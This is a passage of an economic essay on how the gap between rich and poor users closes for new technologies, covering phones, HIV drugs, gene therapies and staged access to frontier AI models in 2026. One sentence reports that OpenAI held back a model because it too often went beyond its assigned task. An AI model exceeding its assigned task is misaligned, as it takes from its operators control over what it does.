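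Their historical example is England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took machines, drawings and craftsmen abroad anyway from the 1780s until the 1840s, when Parliament gave up the bans. The example supports them only in part. England was trying to keep a profitable technology for itself, while a government that restricts AI for safety might persuade its rivals that they are in danger too. We also can't tell from the bans' failure to stop the machines from spreading how much they delayed it.

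Arms control has also achieved more than the comparison suggests. Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many experts feared in the 1960s. Enriched uranium is hard to make, which helped inspectors. The most advanced AI chips are also hard to make, and nearly all of them depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But a finished model is much easier to steal or copy than a bomb, and a treaty that limited AI to nine countries would not prevent explosive growth in those nine.

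Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay explosive growth, but conclude that it is unlikely to block it. To block it in their sense, governments would have to keep growth at ordinary rates for several decades. A treaty that collapsed after ten years would not do that, but it would still move a forecast of 2045 to 2055.

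## Mobile phones and HIV drugs

Regulators and slow companies usually delay a technology for a whole country or industry, while high prices delay it only for people who can't pay. When critics worried that the rich would keep new technologies for themselves, Kurzweil pointed to mobile phones and AIDS drugs, two luxuries that had become cheap. Phones became cheap through early competition among makers and networks, but HIV drugs stayed expensive until campaigners, governments and Indian manufacturers broke the patent holders' control over prices in poor countries.

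### Phones in Africa, ten years later

Motorola launched the first handheld mobile phone, the DynaTAC 8000X, in 1983 at $3,995, or more than $12,000 in today's money. It weighed about 800 grams and needed ten hours of charging for half an hour of talk, which fits Kurzweil's description of early versions as both expensive and bad. Kurzweil recalled in 2005 that a mobile phone in a mid-1990s film still showed that its owner was rich or powerful. Also in 2005, the mobile operators' trade association pooled orders from networks in poor countries, and Motorola agreed to supply a basic phone for less than $40.

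Cheap phones would not have spread far if calls had stayed expensive. Most African governments licensed several competing networks, which kept cutting their prices. Prepaid cards let people buy a few minutes at a time without a contract or a bank account.

The table uses World Bank figures for mobile subscriptions per 100 people. It compares sub-Saharan Africa with the United States when the US had about as many.

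| Year | Subscriptions per 100 people in sub-Saharan Africa | Year the United States had about as many | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 | 1990 | 10 years |
| 2005 | 12 | 1995 | 10 years |
| 2010 | 44 | 2001 | 9 years |
| 2015 | 75 | 2006 | 9 years |

Kurzweil's figure of ten years was right for 2005. He expected the lag to halve by 2015, but in Africa it barely changed. These figures also understate the lag, because many Africans had two or three SIM cards so they could use whichever network was cheapest for a call.

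The poorest countries are further behind. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 57 percent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone (ITU 2026). The United States had that many mobile subscriptions per 100 people in about 2003. Ownership and subscriptions are not quite the same measure, but the lag is around twenty years.

### More phones than data

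About 6.3 billion people now use the internet, and 2 billion do not. ITU also compares rich and poor countries on several other measures.

| Measure in 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged ten and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% | about 1.7 |
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% | 2.9 |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB | 5.9 |
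| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% | 21.5 |

The gap is smallest for owning a phone and largest for access to the newest kind of network. Lack of coverage explains little of why people are offline. About 97 percent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G signal, so at most one in eight of the 2 billion people who are offline lives out of range. The rest may lack a suitable phone, electricity, the skills to use the internet or the money for data. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1 percent of average income, compared with 1.2 percent in the typical country worldwide.

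In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found a similar pattern over two centuries. They studied 25 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in more than 130 countries. Their data show how much each country used a technology each year, such as how many computers it had or how much steel it made in a certain kind of furnace.

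Records seldom show when somebody in a country first used a technology, so Comin and Mestieri inferred the date from the way its use grew. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(use) = a + ln(output) + bt + k × ln(t − T − D)

Here t is the year, T is the year of invention, D is the country's adoption lag in years, and a is its intensity of use. The output term adjusts for the size of the country's economy, and b and k are the same for every country. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and a lower intensity moves it down.

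The last term distinguishes late adoption from low use. Two years after a country adopts a technology, this term grows by k/2 a year, but after twenty years it grows by only k/20. If a country uses few tractors but their number is rising steeply, it probably adopted them recently. If growth has slowed, it probably adopted them long ago and has never used them much.

The average adoption lag was about 44 years, and it was much shorter for recent inventions. Steam and motor ships took about 121 years to reach the average country, while the internet took about seven. Poor countries caught up with rich ones in how early they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. In a 2013 version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that these two trends could explain 80 percent of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

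Their estimates are least certain for phones and the internet, because they had only a few years of data after these technologies reached poor countries. Use in those countries might have caught up later. ITU's figures suggest that phone ownership has partly caught up, but that data use is still far behind.

### Ting's objection

*Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014) is an exchange of letters between Kurzweil and Joseph Ting, who taught public health at an Australian university. Ting feared that people who could afford to improve their bodies and minds would outlive, outdo and perhaps exploit everyone else. Kurzweil answered that the price of information technology falls by about 50 percent a year. Fifteen years earlier, he wrote, only the wealthy could afford mobile phones, but now there were about six billion. He added that 3D printing would make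 physical devices almost free too.

Ting accepted that phones had spread but replied that people did not all have the same kind. He compared the latest iPhone with a Nokia that could not go online, used in a country where mobile data was slow and patchy anyway. He expected a similar gap in human enhancement to last, because sellers charge what the rich will pay and the rich want to stay ahead.

Kurzweil's own figure supports Ting. Suppose the price of a given capability halves every year. One buyer spends $1,000 on a device and another spends $100, so the first gets ten times as much capability. After about 3.3 years the second buyer can get for $100 what the first had bought for $1,000. By then, however, $1,000 buys ten times more again. If one budget is B times the other,

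lag = log₂ B years

but the richer buyer always has B times the capability. A faster fall in prices shortens the lag and leaves the ratio as it was.

How much this ratio matters depends on what people do with the technology. A cheap phone works about as well as an expensive one for calling an ambulance, and a phone that costs ten times as much is rarely ten times as useful. Enhancements that help people win jobs or negotiations are different because their benefit comes from being better than someone else. Ting's argument is therefore much stronger for the brain implants that Kurzweil predicts than for the phones he used as an example.

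### HIV treatment from $10,000 to under $50

Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with effective combinations of drugs in 1996. These antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying but do not remove it from the body, so patients must take them for life. In the late 1990s only about one in a thousand infected people in the developing world had access to them, according to *Patent challenges in the procurement and supply of generic new essential medicines*.

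Around 2000, the companies that developed the drugs charged $10,000 to $15,000 per person per year, according to *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs*. The two prices for branded drugs in the table come from *HIV Treatment as Prevention*, which tracks the price of a common combination of stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine. The $140 price comes from *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest*, a 2005 paper. A generic is a copy of a drug, sold by another company and usually much cheaper.

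| Date | Price per person per year | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | $10,439 | branded combination |
| February 2001 | $350 | generic version that the Indian company Cipla offered to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières |
| September 2001 | $727 | branded combination |
| about 2003 | $140 | Indian generics |
| 2017 | about $75 | newer generic combination with dolutegravir |
| 2023 | under $45 | the same newer combination, bought through the Global Fund |

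The early discounts did not benefit all patients equally. The cheapest combinations contained stavudine, which can damage nerves and change how fat is distributed in the body. *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries* notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended replacing it with tenofovir, a better drug, but that tenofovir combinations cost more. Rich countries had largely stopped using stavudine while many Africans still took it, much as Ting had described with phones. The dolutegravir combination later narrowed the gap, because it is one of the best treatments in rich countries too.

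### Why the price fell

Indian companies could make the drugs because India's 1970 Patents Act did not allow patents on medicines themselves. They could sell a drug that another company had invented as long as they made it by a process they were free to use. They could also put three drugs from rival Western companies into one pill, which was simpler for patients and clinics. Brazil and Thailand started treatment programmes early partly because several important drugs were not patented there and local manufacturers could produce them.

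World trade rules made it harder to export such copies. A 1994 agreement required members of the World Trade Organization to grant 20-year patents on medicines, though poorer members had extra time to comply. A pill legal in India might therefore be illegal to import into an African country where the original drug had a patent. In November 2001 the organization's members issued the Doha Declaration, which confirmed that governments may override patents to protect public health.

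Campaigners did much to bring this about. Thirty-nine drug companies had challenged a South African law in court that would have made it easier to import cheaper medicines, but they dropped the case in April 2001 after protests around the world. Students at Yale, which held the patent on stavudine, campaigned for access to the drug, and in March 2001 Yale and its commercial partner agreed to allow generic versions in South Africa. In *Driving a decade of change*, 't Hoen, Berger and colleagues (2011) credit the fall in prices to political mobilization that allowed other manufacturers to compete.

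The American government was slower to accept the change. *Deadly Alliances*, a critique published in 2005, accuses it of using trade deals with Chile and Thailand to discourage both countries from producing cheaper drugs. India also had to start granting patents on medicines in 2005, so its companies have usually needed a licence to copy newer HIV drugs.

Pooled buying brought prices down further. A factory that makes drugs for a million people can spread its fixed costs over more doses and buy ingredients in bulk, but its owners will build it only if they expect enough orders. In 2003 the Clinton Foundation combined the expected orders of several poor countries and negotiated with Indian manufacturers, who agreed to charge about $140 per patient a year or less.

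Even that price was too high for most of the people who needed treatment, or for their governments. The price had fallen by almost 99 percent, but the WHO estimated at about that time that only 300,000 of the 6 million people who could have benefited immediately were getting the drugs. Aid then paid for much of the treatment. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, started in 2002, and the American AIDS programme PEPFAR followed in 2003. By 2012, nearly 9.7 million people in low- and middle-income countries were on treatment.

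### How many people died in the meantime?

Researchers have studied the delay most closely in South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country. *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* uses a mathematical model to estimate that the country's treatment programme prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, compared with no treatment. If South Africa had followed WHO guidelines quickly and treated most people it had diagnosed, it would have prevented about 2.20 million, or 480,000 more.

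Most of those deaths were not due to the price of the drugs. President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and public clinics began general treatment only in 2004, when generics were already cheap. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* cites an estimate that government policy caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. About 35,000 babies were also born with HIV because the government did not give their mothers a drug that could have protected them.

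Deaths caused by high prices are harder to estimate. In the late 1990s HIV was thought to kill more than 8,000 people a day in the developing world, or about 3 million a year. The United Nations later lowered its estimates, and many of those who died had no clinic to test or treat them. But if cheap drugs and aid could have saved only one in ten, each year of delay led to up to 300,000 deaths. Over the five years from the arrival of effective treatment in 1996 to the first cheap generics in 2001, that would be more than a million deaths. Kurzweil's "millions" is plausible if the drugs could have reached more of these people.

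### Are drugs an information technology?

Kurzweil wrote that the price-performance of drugs doubles every year, as it does for computers. If the price of HIV treatment had halved every year from $10,439 in 2000, it would have reached about $10 in 2010 and one cent in 2020. It was still about $40 in 2023. The newer drugs are safer and easier to take, so patients got a better product for their money, but price-performance did not come close to doubling every year.

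The timing doesn't fit a steady yearly halving either. The price was still above $10,000 four years after effective treatment became available, and then the price of the branded combination fell by 93 percent in 15 months. Halving every year would have reduced it by 58 percent in that time. Drug companies cut their prices because Indian companies were offering the same drugs for much less and the public was angry, not because they had suddenly learned to make pills more cheaply.

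Price changes also varied widely between countries. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* compares the average cost of a year's treatment with the same three drugs in May 2001 and May 2002. In Haiti it fell 88 percent, from $12,569 to $1,484. It fell 11 percent in El Salvador and only 2 percent in Mexico, from $3,914 to $3,820. Because the drugs were the same, the differences must have come from patents, negotiations and competition.

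In the United States, the HIV treatments that guidelines recommended for new patients became about a third more expensive between 2012 and 2018, when their list prices exceeded $36,000 a year. Gilead Sciences (2026), the largest maker of HIV drugs, reported that its HIV sales rose 18 percent in the third quarter to $6.2 billion, partly because it received a higher average price.

Kurzweil's comparison still has some merit. Developing a drug is expensive, but once chemists know the recipe, a factory can often make another dose for very little, much as a software company can make another copy of a program. This explains how the price could fall so far, but it falls only if others are allowed to make the drug or the patent holder chooses to sell it cheaply. In a later prediction, quoted in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, Kurzweil expects the 50 percent yearly fall to spread to housing, clothing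 and everything else people use.

### Lenacapavir

The newest HIV drug to reach Africa, Gilead's lenacapavir, is much closer to Kurzweil's forecast, though its price did not fall by itself. Lenacapavir is a twice-yearly injection that prevents almost all HIV infections. American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025. Its US list price is $28,218 a year, according to the HIV information charity i-Base.

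In October 2024, eight months before that approval, Gilead licensed six manufacturers to make royalty-free generic versions for 120 poorer countries. Filter's *Landmark Deals Drop New Injectable PrEP From $28,000 to $40—for Some* describes two later deals, one arranged by the Clinton Health Access Initiative and its partners and the other by the Gates Foundation, that set a price of about $40 a year, one seven-hundredth of the American price.

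Forty dollars is probably close to the cost of production. HIVMA's *HIV Preventive Treatment Could Be Sold for One Thousandth* (2025) reports that researchers estimated the cost of a generic from the prices of its ingredients. They arrived at $35 to $46 per person per year if manufacturers supplied two million people, and $25 if they supplied five million.

Cullinan (2026) reports in *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* that the American drug regulator approved the first generic, from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, only 16 months after the original. The health agency Unitaid and its partners had given the company money and technical help to develop it. Under the rule Kurzweil proposed in 2005, a new technology should now take two to three years to become cheap and widely used. The drug became cheap sooner than that, but it is not yet widely used.

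The first generic doses reached Zambia on 25 November 2026. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) adds that Uganda expected a delivery within days and that Zimbabwe will get one in early 2027. WPXI's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* reports that clinics should start using the doses within three weeks, after customs clearance, and that demand far exceeds supply.

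African countries had already been receiving Gilead's own version for a year, and more than 125,000 people there had started taking it by November. The number of American users may be no larger. Early in the year, Gilead expected sales of $800 million in 2026, according to the reporter Deena Beasley, which would cover a year of the drug for about 28,000 people at the list price. The number of users must be higher than that, because insurers negotiate discounts and many people started partway through the year. The rich have not had the drug to themselves for long, but supply is far too small everywhere, since about 1.3 million people worldwide catch HIV every year.

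People in middle-income countries may have to wait longest for a price they can afford. i-Base points out that the licences leave out some of the countries where volunteers took part in the main trials, including Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Peru. Gilead has now agreed with the Pan American Health Organization to speed up access throughout Latin America and the Caribbean, but has not announced a price comparable to $40.

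Even if an injection is cheap, patients also need a clinic to give it. Saiqa Mullick of Wits RHI, a South African research institute, told Cullinan that health workers must be confident offering the drug and communities must be involved in introducing it. Aid has also become less reliable. The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025, interrupting HIV services in several African countries.

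### Why gene therapies stay expensive

Gene therapies have so far not fallen in price as mobile phones and HIV drugs did. Casgevy, which American regulators approved in December 2023 for the inherited blood disorder sickle cell disease, has a list price of $2.2 million. Lenmeldy, for a rare brain disease in children, costs $4.25 million. Patients usually need only one treatment, so these prices are less extreme than they look next to the yearly price of a drug that people take for life. An HIV drug priced at $36,000 a year also costs more than $2 million over sixty years.

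To make Casgevy, staff give the patient a drug that moves stem cells from the bone marrow into the blood, then collect the cells, sometimes over several sessions. A factory edits one gene in the cells and tests the product before sending it back, which can take up to six months. Doctors destroy the patient's remaining marrow cells with chemotherapy and put the edited cells in. The patient then spends about a month or more in hospital while the new cells grow. Each patient needs a separately tested batch, because the cells must come from their own body.

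A simple formula shows why this keeps the price up. If F is the cost of developing a treatment, N is the number of patients and v is the cost of treating one more,

average cost per patient = F / N + v

Suppose a drug and a gene therapy each cost $2 billion to develop. The drug reaches a million people and costs $40 per patient to make, so its average cost is $2,040. The gene therapy reaches 5,000 people and costs $200,000 per patient to make and give, so its average cost is $600,000. If the rich paid all the development costs, everyone else could have the drug for $40, but the gene therapy would still cost them $200,000.

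Cheaper labor and equipment can greatly reduce the cost of treatments made for individual patients. In 2023 India approved NexCAR19, which treats some blood cancers by altering the patient's own immune cells. It costs about $50,000, while similar treatments in the United States cost $400,000 or more. American prices therefore cover much more than making the cells. But $50,000 is still over a thousand times the price of a year of generic lenacapavir, and far more than most families in India can afford.

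Some gene therapies don't have to be made separately for each patient. Zolgensma, for a muscle-wasting disease in babies, cost $2.1 million when it went on sale in 2019, even though its manufacturer produces it in batches. Few patients need it, and insurers will pay a lot for one dose that may replace years of other treatment. Competition could lower such a price further than it could lower Casgevy's. Researchers are also trying to edit genes inside the body with injections that a factory could make for many patients at once.

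Kurzweil's brain implants could become cheap or stay expensive. If surgeons have to fit each one, the procedure may account for most of the cost, as with Casgevy. Nanobots that people can swallow or inject would be more like lenacapavir.

### Do the rich pay for everyone else?

The best argument for high early prices is that the product might not exist without them. Motorola spent about $100 million and more than a decade on its first handheld phone, and buyers of the $3,995 phone helped pay for the networks that poorer customers used later. Drug companies also have to pay for the drugs that fail in trials. Gilead spent $1.6 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from sales of existing drugs, mostly in rich countries.

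Charging different prices can also be better for the poor than charging everyone the same. If Gilead had to sell lenacapavir at one price worldwide, it would probably choose a high one and give up its African customers, because it earns so much more from Americans. With separate prices, Americans pay for the research and Zambians pay little more than the cost of making the drug. Drug companies worry that traders will ship the cheap version back to rich countries, or that governments there will demand the same discount, so Gilead's licences limit where the generics can be sold.

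High drug prices pay for more than research. Gilead spent $1.6 billion on research, or about 19 cents of each dollar of its $8.3 billion in product sales. It spent as much on marketing and administration, and paid its shareholders nearly $1.4 billion through dividends and share buybacks. This comparison is a little unfair to Gilead, because it also spent $11.3 billion in nine months on acquisitions, mainly to get drugs that others had developed. Public money also helped to develop some HIV drugs, including stavudine, which came out of government-funded research at Yale.

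The argument fails when the rich don't need the product. Malaria and sleeping sickness mostly affect people who cannot pay high prices, so there are few wealthy early customers to attract developers. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues counted 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999, and only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Governments and charities have since paid for more of this research. Golden Rice also lacked wealthy early customers.

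The argument also doesn't justify making the poor wait. Around 2000, Africa accounted for about 1 percent of the world's drug sales, so companies would have lost very little by allowing cheap HIV drugs there from the start. Americans and Europeans would still have paid for the research. Gilead is now testing a once-a-year version of lenacapavir and has extended its six generic licences to cover it before the trial is finished.

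## Early access to the strongest AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, the developer's own staff use a new model first, sometimes for months before anyone else. Government testers and selected partners often come next, then paying customers, and finally people with free accounts. In principle, everyone with an internet connection could start using the model on the same day, because the developer doesn't need a factory to copy it.

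### Claude Mythos, February to November 2026

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it announced the model but offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that look after important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

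Anthropic restricted access because the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that day. He quotes no date for a general release. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019, which was based on a general fear of the unknown and involved a model that turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had better grounds for its decision, and by June its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

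| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | about 50 partners |
| 2 June | about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | the public (as Fable 5), partners (as Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | no customers, after an order from the American government |
| 26 June | some American organisations (Mythos 5) |
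| 1 July | the public worldwide again (Fable 5) |
| November | the public (Fable 5.2), vetted organisations (Mythos 5.2) |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

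For most purposes, the public got the model 63 days after the first partners and 105 days after Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for access, but ordinary subscribers still cannot use the full model for the restricted subjects, more than nine months after the staff could.

### OpenAI's paying and free users

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spread much faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. A day later OpenAI began offering the model to businesses and to subscribers who pay $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers who pay $20 got it a few hours later, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*.

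So the expensive plans gave subscribers only a few hours' head start. They mainly provide more use. Notebookcheck reports a limit of 50 Astra messages a week in ordinary chat on the $100 plan and 200 on the $200 plan. Subscribers on the $20 plan get limited use of Astra in OpenAI's office and programming tools, but not in ordinary chat. In November OpenAI added a mode that produces text up to 4.5 times as fast. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that individual subscribers need the $200 plan to use it with the cheaper Sol model and a $500 plan to use it with Astra.

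People with free accounts wait longer and get weaker models. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in August they could use only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, though OpenAI promised them unlimited text chats with it in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). In October OpenAI gave everyone GPT-6, a model for everyday conversation. In late November it released the successor, GPT-6.2, only to paying users, and Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that OpenAI gave no date for free accounts.

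OpenAI's release dates since 2020 show how this wait has changed.

| Model | First outside users | Anyone willing to pay | Similar model for free | Wait for free users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | November 2021 | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 29 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | March 2023 | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 14 months |
| o1 | September 2024 | September 2024 | January 2025 (o3-mini) | 4 to 5 months |
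| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | September 2026 | not yet | 3 months so far |

The wait has clearly become much shorter, although the matches are rough and Microsoft offered GPT-4 free in its Bing search engine long before OpenAI did.

OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it too often went beyond its assigned task, according to Denar's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно*. Release dates therefore understate the lead of people inside the company, who may be working with a model that will never be released.

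### Price, scarce computers and competition

Mythos Preview was available only by invitation, so even a bank with enough money could not buy it without one. Price hardly restricted access. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million the model produced, but it also set aside up to $100 million in credits for partners.

Price is a major barrier to ordinary subscriptions in low-income countries. A $20 monthly plan costs $240 a year, which is about 0.3 percent of average income in the United States but more than a fifth in a low-income country, where the average is about $1,100 a year or less.

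Computing power is also scarce. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge extra afterward until it had enough capacity. A company short of capacity has to ration access somehow, and a weekly limit spreads the shortage more evenly than a higher price, which favors the rich.

Competitive motives are harder to prove, because a company can usually give a safety reason for the same decision. Fable 5 also passes on requests that look like distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic says it fears that copies would appear without safeguards. The rule also protects its business. On the other hand, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, one of its main competitors, in the first group of partners, which a company bent on keeping a commercial lead would hardly do. (Google also owns part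 of Anthropic, so it is an unusual competitor.)

Whatever the motive, the developer gains from the delay because its engineers can use the new model to build the next one while rivals still work with older tools.

### Restrictions by nationality

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone.

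The company argued that weaker models on general sale could find the same software flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American organisations, but its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

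The public lost only nineteen days of access, but the precedent may matter more. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If companies can do this reliably, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and Americans would have much less reason to object.

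Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules have changed several times, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a strong chip but not its newest, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Chip controls limit how large a model Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve, but they do not stop anyone in China from using a finished model.

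Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Chip controls probably explain part of this, but American companies also had far more money to spend.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but would still let foreigners use them through websites and apps. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. It would therefore make it harder for a foreign company to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers, but would have little effect on ordinary users.

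### How fast capability gets cheaper

Anthropic's own prices give a first estimate. Suppose a task uses 100,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 / $125 | $5.00 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | $10 / $50 | $2.00 |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | $8 / $40 | $1.60 |

The price fell by 68 percent in seven months, a rate that would cut it to about a seventh in a year. The later models are also better, so the price of a fixed capability fell even faster. But the April price applied to a restricted preview and may have been unusually high.

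In September, within weeks of launching Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which the company describes as nearly as intelligent as Astra for coding and professional work at a fifth of the price.

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of several tests. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. The highest figures probably exaggerate the decline, because they cover only about a year and developers can tune a small model to do well on a well-known test. Even a 9-fold annual drop is much faster than the yearly halving that Kurzweil assumed in his letters to Joseph Ting.

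The rule for two buyers with different budgets can now use a realistic rate. If one budget is B times the other and prices fall f-fold a year,

lag in years = ln B / ln f

A subscriber who pays $500 a month spends 25 times as much as one who pays $20. If prices halved every year, the $20 subscriber could afford the same capability after 4.6 years. If prices fell sevenfold a year, the wait would be 20 months, and if they fell fiftyfold, 10 months.

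Ting's objection still applies, because the richer subscriber will have a stronger model by then. The range of subscription prices has also grown. ChatGPT's most expensive individual plan cost $20 a month in 2023, $200 at the end of 2024 and $500 in November 2026.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it from foreigners or raise its price. Any of the restrictions above can therefore work only until open-weight models catch up with the restricted model.

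Epoch AI's *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) measured this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A year earlier, Epoch had used another method and estimated a lag of about a year. The change in method accounts for some of the difference. Tests with published questions may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, which sometimes do worse on unfamiliar work.

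As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest models. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI already seems to have one. Anthropic's comparison lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61 percent on a test of hacking skill and Mythos 5.1 at 61.7 percent, though the two companies used different tasks.

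The largest open-weight models are free to download, but running them takes several data-centre chips, so most people would have to rent access from a company. The rent is often low because many companies can offer the same model and compete on price, much as Indian manufacturers did with HIV drugs.

### Was Kurzweil right about 2025?

Kurzweil predicted that by 2025 a new technology would take only two to three years to become cheap and widely used. The price of a given AI capability has fallen even faster than that. GPT-4 was the best model on sale in March 2023, and 14 months later OpenAI was offering a better one for free.

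General use has taken longer. The figures for ChatGPT's weekly users come from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users | Growth in the period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| October 2024 | 250 million | 150% |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 220% |
| October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 50% |

Three years after ChatGPT's launch, at the end of the period Kurzweil allowed, about one person in ten was using it in a given week. The figure is now one in seven. Other chatbots have more users still, especially in China, where OpenAI does not offer its service, but many people use more than one chatbot, so the counts overlap. No earlier technology of this kind has reached a billion people so quickly, but chatbots are still a long way from general use.

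ChatGPT has a free version, so a high price cannot explain why most people don't use it. Based on the figures in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), about one in twelve users pays. Most of the others don't have access to the strongest version.

### Use by country and income

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of people in some countries use AI, but that the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

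Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the "Global South". In the first half of the year, the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 percent. Microsoft described this as a widening divide. The gap did grow in percentage points, but the ratio stayed at about 1.75. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 64 percent, while the United States, where most of the leading models come from, had 28.3 percent.

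Microsoft estimates how many people use AI by starting from data on its own products and adjusting for the share of people who use other devices or have no internet access. The estimates are least reliable where few people have a Windows computer, as in most poor countries. Microsoft also counts a person who asks one question the same as one who works with AI all day.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person had about 0.7 percent more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich per person would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The gap in the amount of use is thus wider than the gap Microsoft found in the number of users, as it was with phones and mobile data.

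Claude is especially popular with programmers, and Anthropic does not sell it in China or Russia, so the index is a poor measure of AI use as a whole. Income is also correlated with education, knowledge of English and office work, any of which could cause the difference. A free subscription for everyone in Malawi would not raise AI use there to the American level, because most Malawians are not online.

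### What a two-year lead is worth

The value of early access depends on how fast the economy is growing. If a follower does everything the leader does, but L years later, and both grow at a rate g, then

leader's output / follower's output = (1 + g)^L

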